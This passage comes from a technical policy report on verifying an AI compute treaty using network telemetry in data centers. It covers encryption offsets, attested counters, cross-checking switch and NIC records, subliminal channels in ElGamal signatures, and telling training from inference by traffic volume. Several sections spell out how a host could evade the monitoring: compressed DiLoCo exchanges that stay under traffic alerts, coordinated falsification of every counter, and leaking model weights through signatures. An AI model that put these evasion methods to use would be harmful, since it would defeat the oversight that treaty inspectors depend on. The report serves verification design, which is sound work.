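MACsec, defined in IEEE's *802.1AE*, encrypts traffic on a single hop. *MACsec Enhanced* (Bidgoli, Clayton and colleagues, 2026) explains that in a network with routers, each router has to decrypt a packet, read its destination and encrypt it again. With an offset of 0, someone watching the link can see the hardware addresses of the devices at its two ends, but not the packet's original source or final destination. An offset of 30 leaves 30 bytes unencrypted, enough for a 2-byte type field, a 20-byte IPv4 header and an 8-byte UDP header. An offset of 50 does the same for the longer IPv6 header. The packet's true endpoints and the port number that marks RoCE are then readable, but the RDMA details that follow are not.

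MACsec also has a privacy option, which a clause would have to rule out or restrict because the option is designed to hide most of the metadata that the clause would disclose. In a 2019 draft amendment, the IEEE describes the option's purpose as hiding end users' hardware addresses and protecting against analysis of the "sizes and timing" of frames.

Bidgoli and colleagues, who work mostly for telecom companies and equipment makers, propose changing MACsec so that packets stay encrypted from the first router to the last. The IEEE has not adopted the proposal, which would leave the IP header unencrypted and not covered by the authentication tag. Readable addresses on every link might help an inspector, but anyone on the path could change them without the encryption revealing it. A clause should therefore require headers to be authenticated as well as readable, since a requirement for readability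 alone would allow this arrangement.

In IPsec's transport mode, the security header goes behind the packet's own IP header, so the real addresses stay readable. Tunnel mode wraps the whole packet in a new one that shows only the addresses of the two gateways, so the traffic of thousands of machines behind those gateways would look like one large flow between two machines. IPsec's current packet format, ESP, has no setting that leaves part of the protected data readable, so even in transport mode an observer can see addresses and lengths but none of the RoCE fields.

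Google's PSP protocol added such a setting, the crypt offset. *Enhanced Encapsulating Security Payload (EESP)* (Klassert, Antony and Hopps, 2026), a working draft from August 2026 that engineers may still change or abandon, would bring it to IPsec. The draft gives telemetry as one reason to let devices along the route read part of the protected data, and it lets the sender expose up to 252 bytes.

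The draft limits how much of a packet can be left readable but sets no minimum, so a treaty clause would have to add one. The two ends negotiate a maximum offset, and the receiver must drop any packet that exceeds it. The sender may expose less, and the offset may change from packet to packet. Checking compliance with a minimum would be easy because each packet states its offset in a readable field. The draft is also unclear about tunnels. One passage requires the longer packet format whenever the offset is in use, while another requires the shorter format in tunnel mode. A treaty could not rely on readable headers inside a tunnel until this conflict is resolved.

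Encryption starts at a single byte and everything before that byte stays readable, so the host cannot reveal one field without revealing the fields before it. In RoCE in transport mode, the UDP header and the base transport header take up the first 20 bytes. The extended RDMA header comes next, and in it the access key comes before the transfer length. A clause that required the transfer length would therefore also expose the access key, which a machine presents to write into another machine's memory. The inspector can add up the bytes without the transfer length field, because the IP header already gives the length of each packet. For RoCE, byte 20 therefore looks like the natural place to start encrypting.

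Ultra Ethernet has one setting for the byte where authentication starts and another for the byte where encryption starts. Both apply to a whole "secure domain", a group of NICs that communicate under a common secret. This is convenient for a treaty because one entry in a configuration file covers many machines. But packets don't carry these settings, so an inspector can't tell from a captured packet alone where the ciphertext begins. The host would have to hand over the configuration.

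The Ultra Ethernet Consortium recommends encrypting everything behind the security header. A clause that required more readable fields would make hosts depart from that advice. They would have little guidance for doing so, because the consortium's threat model excludes attacks that exploit information in the readable headers.

Even under the recommended setting, the IP addresses and packet length stay readable. So does the security header, which is 12 or 16 bytes long and contains a 24-bit number for the secure domain and a counter that the NIC uses to make sure no nonce repeats. An inspector who captured two packets sent by the same NIC under the same key could probably estimate from their counters how many packets the NIC sent in between. The consortium also describes a setup in which every job has its own secure domain. If a clause required that setup, the domain number would show which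 machines were working together, and the host would not have to expose any additional field.

Addresses and lengths are also all a flow record needs. A host can leave these readable under any of the protocols in the table while encrypting everything that belongs to RDMA itself. Tunnels would hide them. If negotiators could get only one of the two rules, a ban on tunnels that hide the endpoints would be more useful than a generous offset.

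Ultra Ethernet also shows how often the technical annex might need revision. The Ultra Ethernet Consortium's *UE Specification 1.0.3 release notes* (2026) list four versions of the standard between June 2025 and July 2026. The latest version keeps the section on the two offsets but makes corrections that conforming devices must adopt.

### Labels that explain the traffic

Headers exist to deliver packets, so they don't show what a packet is for. A block of 400 megabytes could be part of a gradient, a KV cache or a backup. Cankaya proposes that the host attach a label to each transfer, with the job's ID, the type of tensor (the block of numbers being sent, such as a gradient or an activation), the layer of the model, the position in the text and the training step. When a tap captured a sample, a separate cluster could then use the label to look up the declared job, repeat that step of the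 computation and compare the results, without first having to work out what the sample was.

The labels would add very little traffic. A 15-byte label could hold a 4-byte job ID, a 1-byte tensor type, a 2-byte layer number, a 4-byte text position and a 4-byte training step. Even if every packet with a 4,096-byte payload carried a label, traffic would grow by less than half a percent.

Packet formats can have room for readable metadata. The draft successor to IPsec's packet format has an options field of up to 255 bytes that stays readable and that the authentication tag covers. It also reserves some option types for private use. Ultra Ethernet already has a job identifier, but the consortium recommends starting encryption before that field.

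A label is only the host's claim until somebody checks it. Under the Ultra Ethernet standard, privileged software on each machine assigns the job identifier, and the standard assumes that nobody has compromised this software. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud company that wants to keep its customers apart. It does not suit an AI agreement, where the party under suspicion owns the machine and controls that software.

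Cankaya's own check is to repeat the computation, which requires the captured tensor or at least a hash of it that the host can match. If the payload is encrypted and nobody kept the key, the inspector has only ciphertext, which repeating the computation cannot reproduce. The inspector can then compare the label only with the other readable fields. Suppose the host declares a model with 100 billion parameters and sends its gradients at 2 bytes per parameter. Each full set of gradients is 200 gigabytes, so the host would have to explain flows labeled "gradient" that moved ten times as much per step. This comparison would catch careless lies, but not a host that trained a forbidden model of the same size on the same schedule, because every label and byte count would match the declaration.

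### What QUIC's spin bit suggests about voluntary signals

Network engineers have already negotiated over a field whose only purpose was to inform outsiders. QUIC, a protocol that carries a large share of web traffic, encrypts nearly all of its control information. Network operators objected because they had been using the equivalent fields in older protocols to measure delays. After a long argument, the designers left one bit unencrypted so that operators could still measure them.

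The server sets this "spin bit" to the latest value it received from the client, and the client sets it to the opposite of the latest value it received from the server. The bit therefore flips once per round trip, and an observer on the path can measure the delay by timing the flips.

The 2021 QUIC standard makes the bit optional. Either end can decline to take part, and one that declines may send any value, though random values are recommended. Even an end that takes part must switch the bit off on at least one in every 16 connections or network paths, chosen at random. The designers added this rule so that those who always refuse would not stand out. An observer who sees no regular flips therefore can't tell whether someone is hiding something.

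The packet's authentication tag covers the spin bit, so an outsider can't change it unnoticed, but the two ends can fill it with noise without affecting delivery. A false destination address sends the packet to the wrong place. The host can still disguise where traffic goes by assigning addresses as it pleases and routing packets through a relay, but this takes some effort and leaves traces in other machines' traffic. A false job label takes no effort and, like a false spin bit, has no effect on delivery.

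This arrangement made sense for the web because the observers were not trying to catch anyone, but a treaty clause would have to make each field compulsory and require the host to explain any missing value. It should also rely as much as possible on fields that the network needs to work, and use labels mainly to decide which traffic to look at first.

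## Why should an inspector believe the host's counters and flow summaries?

Suppose machine A sends machine B 30 gigabytes in one minute, and the host wants the inspector to believe it was 3. The flow record for this transfer goes through five steps, and a false figure can enter at any of them.

| Step | What should happen | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Counting | A's NIC adds the length of each packet to a counter | The NIC skips some packets, or the traffic leaves through a port that nobody counts |
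| Aggregating | Software groups the counts by source, destination and connection | The software drops a flow, merges two flows or enters a false address |
| Exporting | The NIC sends the record to a collector in a format such as IPFIX or its predecessor, NetFlow | Records go missing, or the template misdescribes a field |
| Signing | A device signs the batch with its private key | The batch is already false, or somebody has copied the key |
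| Checking | The inspector verifies the signature and looks for missing batches | The inspector mistakes a valid signature for a true count |

A digital signature is a number that the device computes from the batch and a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a holder of the private key signed the batch and that it hasn't changed since. But if the network interface card (NIC) recorded 3 gigabytes when the true amount was different, the signature on that record would still be valid. Serial numbers would reveal a missing batch, but not a cable left out of every batch.

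Hash commitments have the same limit. *Towards Verifiable Network Telemetry without Special Purpose Hardware* (An, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) simulates four routers that publish a hash of their NetFlow logs every five seconds, so any later edit to a log produces a mismatch. The design assumes that each router records its traffic accurately. It would expose a host that came under suspicion in June and rewrote its records for March, but not a host that falsified its records from the start.

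An honest host's equipment can also report wrong data. *CrossCheck* (Krentsel, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) reviews five years of major outages on a large cloud company's long-distance network. In more than a third of them, the root cause was wrong information about the network reaching the software that controls it. The paper also describes a bug that made routers send some telemetry messages twice, with one copy reporting that no packets had arrived. An inspector who treated every mismatch as cheating would often accuse honest hosts, but once inspectors are used to bugs, a dishonest host can pass off false data as the result of one.

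### Who could do the counting?

The cheapest arrangement is to let the host's own software count the traffic. Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, built a slightly stronger version, in which the host installs a monitoring program that the inspector supplies. Their prototype ran on two servers with two accelerators each and sampled the network counters every 15 seconds. The host then has to attest that the program covers every link between servers and that nobody has tampered with the figures. Under the proposal, this attestation can be anything from a bare promise to proof from special hardware. With a bare promise, the inspector gains little from supplying the program, since the host's administrators control the machine it runs on and can give it any numbers they like.

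The hardware version relies on remote attestation, which *A Survey on Hardware Approaches for Remote Attestation in Network Infrastructures* (Sfyrakis and Gross, 2020) describes as follows. The inspector sends the device a fresh random number, which keeps the device from replaying an old answer. A protected chip signs this number together with hashes of the software that the device has loaded, and the inspector compares the hashes with those of the approved software. A NIC or switch could use this process to show that it had loaded the agreed counting program. However, an attacker may be able to change a program after it has loaded, and even an uncompromised NIC counts only the packets that pass through it.

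A trusted execution environment protects a program while it runs. *TRUSTSKETCH* (Cheng, Apostolaki and colleagues, 2024) uses one to protect the software that cloud companies run to measure their customers' traffic. It is meant to guard against a customer who breaks out of a rented virtual machine, takes over the server and falsifies the counts. The software keeps a "sketch", a small table of counters used to estimate the size of each flow without storing a record for it. For each packet, the software uses hashes of the addresses to pick one counter in every row and adds one to each. The smallest of a flow's counters is the estimate of its packet count. Overwriting 20 percent of the counters with random numbers could produce errors of 100 percent.

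Putting the sketch in an enclave, Intel's version of a trusted execution environment, protects the counters. But packets travel between the enclave and the NIC through ordinary memory, where an attacker can still add, drop or alter them. The enclave and the NIC therefore each compute a keyed hash of the packet headers they handle and compare results about once a second. In tests, the system detected injected packets and altered headers within about a second. It reduced throughput by 7 percent and added 6 microseconds of delay.

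These are good results, but for an easier problem than the treaty one. Cheng and colleagues trust the NIC and the cloud company, and their suspect is a customer. Under a treaty, the suspect is the host, which may also control the NIC's software. The enclave also receives only packets that pass through the server's software, which RDMA traffic bypasses. The system can't monitor traffic between two virtual machines on one server either, because that traffic never reaches the NIC. AI racks have the same gap on a much larger scale, because accelerators within a rack exchange data over dedicated links. The comparison of keyed hashes is probably the idea most worth borrowing, and a NIC and a switch could also do it if they had the hardware.

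Finally, the inspector could bring a counting device and attach it to the links. This removes most of the inspector's doubts about the counting, but it puts a foreign device next to the host's most sensitive traffic.

### Why neither side's chips may be good enough

Attestation depends on a key that the manufacturer controls. Sfyrakis and Gross note that the root key of a Trusted Platform Module, the security chip in many servers, is created when the chip is made, and that Intel supplies the key for checking its enclaves. A Chinese inspector at an American site would therefore have to believe that the US government could not persuade, force or trick Intel into certifying a fake enclave. An American inspector would have the same problem with a Chinese manufacturer. Buying from a third country helps only if neither rival has compromised that country's supply chain.

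An inspector can take a chip apart and still miss tampering. Researchers have changed how a chip behaves by altering the chemical doping of a few transistors, which adds no circuitry and is very hard to see even under an electron microscope. A NIC altered this way could count correctly only until a certain packet arrived. The host could practice on identical NICs for months before using the flaw at a declared site. The host also can't establish that the inspector's device has no hidden function, so each side may reject the other's hardware for much the same reason.

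Attested devices are still useful because subverting 10,000 NICs takes more people and time than editing one database, and one of those people may reveal the scheme. But a clause that relied on attested devices alone would fail if a single manufacturer cooperated with the host.

### Checks that need no trusted chip

Suppose a switch connects four machines, A, B, C and D. In one minute, A sends B 30 gigabytes, B sends C 30, C sends A 30, and D sends A 2. The transfer from A to B should appear in at least six places, because A and B each keep a flow record, their NICs each keep a port counter, and the switch counts both incoming and outgoing traffic. The host then changes A's flow record of that transfer from 30 to 3.

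| Gigabytes in one minute | True value | One false entry | Six false entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| A's record of its flow to B | 30 | **3** | **3** |
| Sent by A's NIC | 30 | 30 | **3** |
| Received by the switch from A | 30 | 30 | **3** |
| Sent by the switch to B | 30 | 30 | **3** |
| Received by B's NIC | 30 | 30 | **3** |
| B's record of its flow from A | 30 | 30 | **3** |
| Total into the switch | 92 | 92 | 65 |
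| Total out of the switch | 92 | 92 | 65 |

If the host falsifies only A's record, that record differs by 27 gigabytes from A's port counter, the switch's counts and B's entries. If the host also lowers A's port counter and the switch's count of what it received from A, the switch appears to have received 65 gigabytes and sent 92. A switch can't do that unless it is copying packets to several receivers, which the records would also have to show. The records agree again only if the host changes all six entries, or ten on a route through three switches.

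Krentsel and colleagues use the same redundancy to find errors in real networks. Their system compares the counters at both ends of each link, and the reported traffic between each pair of routers with the counters along its route. A broken counter causes a local mismatch, while a wrong traffic figure disagrees with the counters along the whole route. The system ran alongside a production network for four weeks, caught the one known case of wrong input and raised no false alarms. In simulations it detected every error of 5 percent or more in the reported traffic and raised no false alarms even when 30 percent of the router data was missing or corrupted.

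An AI cluster would need tighter limits than that. On a fully loaded 400-gigabit port, 5 percent is 2.5 gigabytes per second, about as much as Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured between their two servers during training. Devices read their counters at slightly different moments, so some disagreement is unavoidable, but it should be small. If two clocks differ by a millisecond, the counts on an 800-gigabit port can differ by 100 megabytes, which is less than 0.01 percent of the traffic in a 15-second interval at full load. Differences in how devices count headers, encryption overhead and dropped packets are larger but fairly predictable, so an inspector could correct for them.

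The last column of the table shows the bigger problem. Krentsel and colleagues tested accidental faults, which are uncoordinated. A host that controls every counter can subtract the same 27 gigabytes from all of them, and a script could do this for thousands of machines. Matching counters are therefore weak evidence against a host that coordinates its false reports, unless the inspector has some measurements of its own.

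An inspector doesn't need to measure many links. Suppose the site has 10,000 machine links and a hidden job uses 500 of them. An inspector who measured 20 random links each day would have about a 64 percent chance of hitting at least one of the 500 on the first day, and about a 95 percent chance within three days. By the figures in the 2025 draft agreement, 500 H100 chips would need more than three weeks to reach its training limit, so three days is soon enough. The host must sign its records before it learns which links the inspector chose, or it could report only those links correctly. It also must not be able to pause the hidden job when inspectors approach. Both sides could install optical splitters on many links in advance and let the inspector choose secretly which ones to read. A splitter diverts some of the light in a fiber, and the host can examine it fairly easily because it contains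 no electronics.

None of this helps detect a cable that is missing from the records, since neither end is recorded and the remaining figures still balance. Someone has to compare the cables in the building with the declared network plan, and seal or remove unused ports. Sampling makes this manageable, although the samples have to be large. If inspectors check 300 randomly chosen NICs at a site with 100,000 and find no undeclared cable, they can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 1 percent have one. But 1 percent is 1,000 machines, which could reach the draft agreement's limit in about 12 days with one H100 chip each. Checking 3,000 NICs and finding no undeclared cable would reduce the possible number to about 100 machines, which would need almost four months.

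The inspector can check the counting with test traffic, for example by picking machines A and B at random and requiring A to send B one million packets with 4,096-byte payloads. With 62 bytes of headers and checksums per packet, the flow records at both ends should show 4.158 gigabytes. A total of 4.096 gigabytes would mean that a device was leaving out the headers and checksums. Such tests are good at finding faults and misunderstood definitions but less useful against deliberate cheating, because a rigged NIC could count every test correctly and falsify only the counts for traffic between certain machines. The test packets should at least look like ordinary traffic and arrive without warning.

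### The sensor that might be a spy

The host also has reason to distrust the inspector. A device that the inspector supplies or controls would send signed reports out of a secret facility every few seconds, and the host has to worry that the reports might contain other information. Gustavus Simmons, a cryptographer at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, worked on this problem for nuclear treaties.

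The problem came from plans to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. According to *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, the United States and the Soviet Union had decided to place sensors in each other's nuclear facilities. The side receiving the data wanted to be sure that the host had not forged it, and the host wanted to be sure that the sensor reported only what the two sides had agreed on. Ordinary encryption would have prevented forgery, but the host could not have read the messages to check what they contained.

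*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) describes a solution that used two keys. The sensor added an agreed pattern, such as 16 zeros, to each measurement and encrypted the result with a secret key. The host held only the decryption key, so it could open each message and confirm that it contained the expected measurement and the zeros before passing it on. It couldn't forge a message, because a made-up one had only about a 1 in 65,000 chance of ending in 16 zeros when decrypted. With a single shared key, the host could have forged messages, so the inspector would have had to withhold the key until each message had gone out, and the host couldn't have checked messages before passing them on.

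Simmons then found a flaw in the two-key method. If every measurement has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text, the sensor can send one hidden bit to an inspector who knows both forms by choosing which one to use. Simmons called this a subliminal channel. The host can't detect it by reading the messages, because both forms decrypt to the text it expects.

Digital signatures can offer far more room. In the ElGamal scheme, one of his examples, the public values are a large prime p and a number w. The device has a private key u. To sign a report m, it picks a random number r, computes x = wʳ mod p, and finds the y that satisfies

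m = ux + ry (mod p − 1)

The signature is the pair (x, y). Now suppose that the device uses a secret message m\* in place of the random r. The signature is still valid, and anyone with the public key can confirm that. But an inspector who built the device, and therefore knows u, can solve the equation for the secret:

m\* = (m − ux) · y⁻¹ (mod p − 1)

If the device encrypts m\* first, the result looks like any other random number. Even a spy who doesn't know u can receive a few bits. As Anderson and colleagues explain, the device can keep trying values of r until the last ten bits of x match the secret, which takes about a thousand attempts.

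In *The history of subliminal channels* (1998), Simmons recalls that in 1978 the United States was considering a system that would tell the Soviet Union how many of 1,000 silos held Minuteman missiles, but not which ones. ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018) retells the story in more detail. Each silo would have had a sealed unit with a cryptographic module built by the Soviets. Simmons saw that the module could be used to leak the missiles' locations, which might have made a surprise attack on them possible. Ten bits would have been enough to identify one silo out of 1,000. The NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, accepted that this could work in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent. The United States never used the system, reportedly because of its cost. A reader of the blog doubted that SALT II limited Minuteman missiles in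 the way the story requires and suggested that Simmons had confused two missile types, but the flaw in the cryptography doesn't depend on that detail.

A data center would produce far more signatures than a missile field. If 100,000 NICs each signed a counter report every 15 seconds, the site would send 576 million signatures a day. Simmons estimated that popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. At 200 bits, that is 14.4 gigabytes a day, enough to leak 500 gigabytes of model weights in about five weeks. Signing once an hour would cut the leak to 60 megabytes a day, and the same theft would take about 23 years. But two signatures could still carry a 256-bit encryption key, and an inspector who had recorded the encrypted traffic from a link could then read everything that key protected.

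### Keeping the signatures clean

The channel exists because the signer can choose a random number. Deterministic signature schemes are meant to remove that choice, but not all of them enforce it. Ed25519, a common one, calculates the number from the private key and the report, but a rigged device could ignore this rule and its signature would still pass the public check. The host could catch this only by repeating the calculation with the private key, which would also let the host forge reports.

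Stricter schemes allow exactly one valid signature for each report. RSA signatures with fixed padding have this property if the key is properly formed, and the host can verify them with the public key alone. They take 384 bytes at a common key size, instead of 64. Counter reports for the 100,000-NIC site would grow from about 65 to about 250 gigabytes a day, which seems tolerable. Signing hourly batches would avoid most of the increase.

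*Subliminalfree Authentication and Signature* (Desmedt, 1988) describes a scheme in which the host helps choose the random number. The device picks a random value and sends the host a commitment to it. The host replies with a second random value, and the device must combine the two and use the result. The device then reveals its own value so the host can check the calculation. Neither side controls the outcome, but the exchange takes several messages per signature, which would be awkward at 576 million signatures a day.

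Clean signatures don't help if the device can hide information in the report itself, for example in the last digits of a byte count. If the host's counter and the inspector's may differ by 100 megabytes because of clock differences, a rigged device can choose among roughly 100 million plausible values and so hide about 26 bits in each report. Rounding would remove most of this freedom. A better fix may be the marker packets that Cheng and colleagues use to mark the end of each interval for the enclave and the NIC. If both counters stopped at the same marker, their totals should agree exactly, and the host could reject any report that differed by a single byte.

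Reports should also have a fixed length, a fixed order of fields and no optional parts. Their timing should be fixed too, because a device could signal by sending some reports a few microseconds late. Desmedt notes that digital protocols can't prevent signals hidden in timing or in the physical waveform. The host could receive each report first, keep a copy, compare it with its own counts and send it on from its own transmitter at a set time. The delay would have to be short and the same for every report. The inspector could use serial numbers to tell whether the host had withheld any reports.

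A device could still leak a little information by deliberately producing an invalid report, because when the host stops the report, the resulting gap conveys a bit. Desmedt considers this acceptable because the host can see it happen. A clause could let the host replace the device, with the inspector watching, after a set number of such failures.

In *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988), Simmons met both sides' demands by chaining together an authentication method from each party. Each party then has to trust only the part it contributed, nobody can forge data undetected unless all the parties conspire, and no data have to stay secret from anyone involved. In a data center, every flow summary could carry one signature from the host's device and one from the inspector's. Simmons assumed that a suitable sensor already existed, and dealt only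 with tampering after it had taken its measurement. The signatures wouldn't show whether the original count was accurate, so the inspector would still need the comparisons between machines, the cable checks and the random measurements.

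## What can an inspector learn from the disclosed fields?

Even when an inspector has cross-checked the records and is satisfied that they describe the traffic correctly, they contain little more than addresses, byte counts and times. The inspector has to infer from these what the machines were doing. How much the inspector can infer depends on the question and on which design supplies the records.

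| Question | Port counters | Flow records | Header samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a large job running? | Yes, if it spans several servers | Yes, and they show which servers | Only on the sampled links |
| How many accelerators does it join? | Roughly, if different jobs have different rhythms | Yes, with a list of which addresses share a server | No |
| Is it training or inference? | Often, if read every second | More reliably, because they show where the data went | Little that flow records don't show |
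| Does it match the declaration? | Only gross mismatches | Size, schedule and layout | Whether the flow records fit the packets on a link |
| How much computation did it use? | No | An upper limit | No |

None of the three designs shows which model ran, on what data, or for what purpose.

### Finding a job and counting its accelerators

LLMPrism, a system for diagnosing slow training jobs, has run since October 2024 on a large production platform where customers train language models. The company that runs the platform can't look inside its customers' jobs, so LLMPrism works from flow records. Each record holds a start time, source and destination addresses, the switches on the route, a size and a duration. A treaty clause based on flow records would disclose much the same fields, except for the switches.

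1. It groups accelerators that exchange data, directly or through a chain of others. Different customers' jobs have no reason to communicate, so accelerators in one group belong to the same job.
2. It looks for gaps in the traffic between each pair of accelerators. Training repeats the same step thousands of times, and the gaps show where one step ends and the next begins.
3. It checks how much the sizes of a pair's flows vary within a step. Pipeline partners keep passing each other activations in blocks of the same shape, so their flows are nearly all the same size. Data-parallel partners exchange gradients in chunks of several sizes.
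4. It rebuilds the job's timeline. The gradient exchange marks the end of each step, and the pipeline flows show when each stage passed on its work.

The first step, working out which accelerators belong to the same job, needs information that flow records don't contain. Suppose a job uses two servers with eight accelerators each, and each accelerator sends data over the network only to its counterpart in the other server. The flow records then show eight unconnected pairs, because the traffic inside each server uses other links. LLMPrism can group the pairs into one job only because it also has the physical topology, including which accelerators share a server. A treaty inspector would need the same information from the host.

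From one minute of flow records, LLMPrism correctly identified every job and its types of parallelism. Its timelines were accurate to within 0.3 percent, or 30 milliseconds in a ten-second step. An inspector could hardly hope for better results, but the customers had no reason to disguise their traffic. The platform was also built for training, so the results don't show whether LLMPrism would misclassify a busy inference service as a training run.

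Port counters alone can indicate which accelerators are doing the same work. *SkeletonHunter* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that finds network faults in an Alibaba training cloud with more than 40,000 accelerators. The company didn't want to modify software inside its customers' jobs to record individual connections, so the system reads each NIC's throughput once a second. It converts these readings into frequencies and groups the NICs whose traffic rises and falls in the same rhythm. Accelerators that hold the same part of different copies of the model do the same work at the same time, so their NICs should end up in one group.

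The size of a group therefore gives the number of copies of the model. A job with 512 accelerators in groups of eight has eight copies, each spread over 64 accelerators. The order of the bursts then separates the pipeline stages, because the first stage's bursts come before the second's.

But SkeletonHunter can use the cloud's own records of how many accelerators each job has and where they are. An inspector with only port counters would have to separate jobs by the rhythm of their traffic, and could easily mistake two jobs with similar steps for one. Liu and colleagues also report accuracy figures for finding network faults, not for working out how a job is laid out.

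The reporting interval limits which rhythms the inspector can detect. Detection requires at least two readings per cycle, so counters read every 15 seconds can show only cycles of 30 seconds or more. According to Liu and colleagues, a training step on their platform typically takes about 30 seconds. Training Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a language model with 405 billion parameters, took only about six seconds per step. One-second readings would capture both, and the extra data would be easy to store.

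Neither LLMPrism nor SkeletonHunter can find a job that stays inside one server, because it sends nothing over the network they monitor. At the speed the 2025 draft agreement assumes for an H100, a server with eight of them would reach 10²² FLOP, where supervision starts, in about 15 days. An inspector who measures only traffic between racks would also miss jobs that stay inside one rack. A rack with 72 H100s would reach the 10²⁴ limit in a little over five months, and the chips in today's 72-chip racks are considerably faster.

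### Telling training from inference by volume

Gradients take up far more space than text. Scher and Thiergart calculate the traffic in and out of a group of 128 H100s that holds one copy of Llama 3.1 405B. During training, the group sends and receives a full set of gradients at every step. At 2 bytes per parameter, that is about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes per second in each direction. If the group serves the model instead, it takes in about 40,000 tokens a second. At 17 bits per token, that is 85 kilobytes per second, about 1.5 million times less.

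Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested the idea on a small prototype, which used NVIDIA A100 accelerators and linked two servers by 100-gigabit Ethernet. They trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and a smaller mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. Traffic between the servers averaged 2 to 3 gigabytes per second for both models, and about 1 gigabyte per second in another training run. When they served a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, traffic averaged about 10 kilobytes per second.

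Based on these results, they proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second between servers. A second alert goes off if more than 2 gigabytes cross the link within an hour. Either rule would have caught the training runs, but ordinary inference can also come close to the limit or exceed it:

- **Loading a model.** Before a server can answer anything, it has to fetch the model, and this produced a spike far above the limit. At 2 bytes per parameter, the 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes, which would need 39 hours at 1 megabyte per second. Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest allowing rare bursts, or sending each model through a trusted server that checks it first. They also note that loading sends data in one direction, while training sends it both ways.
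- **Generating images.** At one request every two seconds, image traffic peaked at about 700 kilobytes per second. Twice as many requests could break the limit. Short videos caused less traffic because each took so long to compute.

The researchers then tried to get a training run past the limit with DiLoCo, a method that reduces communication. Each server trained its own copy of the 8-billion-parameter model for 500 steps before the two servers exchanged their changes. Total traffic fell from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The link carried no traffic between exchanges, but each exchange still ran at 150 to 200 megabytes per second and set off the alert.

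This shows that the alerts catch an off-the-shelf version of DiLoCo, but a host could adapt it. One full set of changes for this model is 16 gigabytes at 2 bytes per parameter. A server that stayed under 2 gigabytes an hour could complete one exchange every eight hours. With ten-second steps, that is one exchange per 2,880 steps, nearly six times the interval in the test, and the model would probably learn less well. Compression makes evasion much easier. Scher and Thiergart cite a method that shrank gradients by a factor of 117 without harming fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model. If this worked equally well with DiLoCo, the server could complete an exchange about every four minutes without setting off either alert.

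A larger model would be harder to hide this way. Even with the same compression, Llama 3.1 405B would need about three and a half hours per exchange, roughly as long as 2,000 of its training steps. A volume limit works best against the largest models, but small models can also break the 2025 draft's rule. Training a model with 8 billion parameters on about 21 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ FLOP.

### Why inference is not always quiet

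The 10 kilobytes per second came from a model that fit on one server. Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that production services often spread one model over dozens of accelerators on many servers, and that their test didn't cover this. In such a service, the servers exchange the model's intermediate results as well as text.

In Llama 3.1 405B, each token passes between layers as 16,384 numbers, or 32,768 bytes, compared with about 2 bytes as text. If a host split the model between two groups of machines and processed 40,000 tokens a second, about 1.3 gigabytes per second would pass from one group to the other. This is a hundredth of the gradient traffic that Scher and Thiergart calculate, but about as much as Sarbakysh and Moskvin measured during training on their small cluster. A limit based on that measurement would therefore flag an honest service.

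Other ways of splitting a model, including tensor parallelism, can also produce heavy traffic (*Understanding and Improving Communication Performance in Multi-node LLM Inference*, 2025). Mixture-of-experts models send each token to the accelerators that hold the parts of the model it needs. *ExpertPlex* (2026) describes a system for serving such models. The system treats bandwidth between servers as scarce and, where possible, routes traffic from prompt processing and answer generation along separate paths so that the two don't compete for it.

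Traffic also depends on load. *Communicate the Change* (2026) finds that bandwidth limits how fast a mixture-of-experts model can exchange data while it processes prompts. When the model generates answers, bandwidth becomes the limit only if each accelerator handles many requests at once, about 1,024 for the model tested and about 256 for larger models. The same service could therefore show light traffic at night and heavy traffic in the afternoon.

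Even a service that sends out only text produces more traffic than the simple estimates suggest. Sarbakysh and Moskvin calculate that 72 accelerators serving DeepSeek-R1 would need about 1.4 megabytes per second, counting only 2 bytes per token, and this is already above their limit. If each token takes 250 bytes with packaging, as Cankaya has it, 128 accelerators at full load would send about 48 megabytes per second. Scher and Thiergart consider a version of Llama training that sends 100 times less data per exchange and exchanges it 100 times less often. It would need only about 13 megabytes per second, so a port counter could show more traffic from a legal chatbot than from an illegal training run.

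Flow records help here because they show where the data went, which is a strong reason to prefer them over port counters. A chatbot's answers leave the site, while gradients usually go to other accelerators within it, and an equal amount comes back. But if the records reduce every external address to "outside", as in the illustrative schedule, gradients sent to another data center would look like chatbot traffic. The inspector might still notice that incoming and outgoing volumes were almost equal, which would be unusual for a chatbot.

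Some jobs don't fit either category. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a task and then learns from them, so most of the work is inference. LoRA, a cheaper form of fine-tuning, adjusts only a small set of added parameters, so there is less data to exchange. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test reinforcement learning, LoRA, or scientific computing such as weather simulation. If a treaty counts reinforcement learning as training, a limit on traffic volume may miss much of it.

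### What chip and power readings add

Readings from the accelerators can fill some of these gaps. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) trained a classifier on nine measurements that NVIDIA chips already provide. These are processor and memory use, the amount of memory occupied, power, temperature, two clock speeds, and the data going in and out over the chip's connection to its server. The classifier takes one reading a second and has no access to the model or its data.

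The readings came from 1,404 runs on nine types of accelerator, covering training, inference and other work such as cryptocurrency mining and scientific simulation. The classifier correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2 percent of the time. Much of the signal comes from the backward pass, in which a training program calculates gradients after computing an answer. This takes about twice as much arithmetic as computing the answer, so training uses roughly three times as much energy per token as inference with the same model. A host can spread this energy use over time, but can't avoid it without training less.

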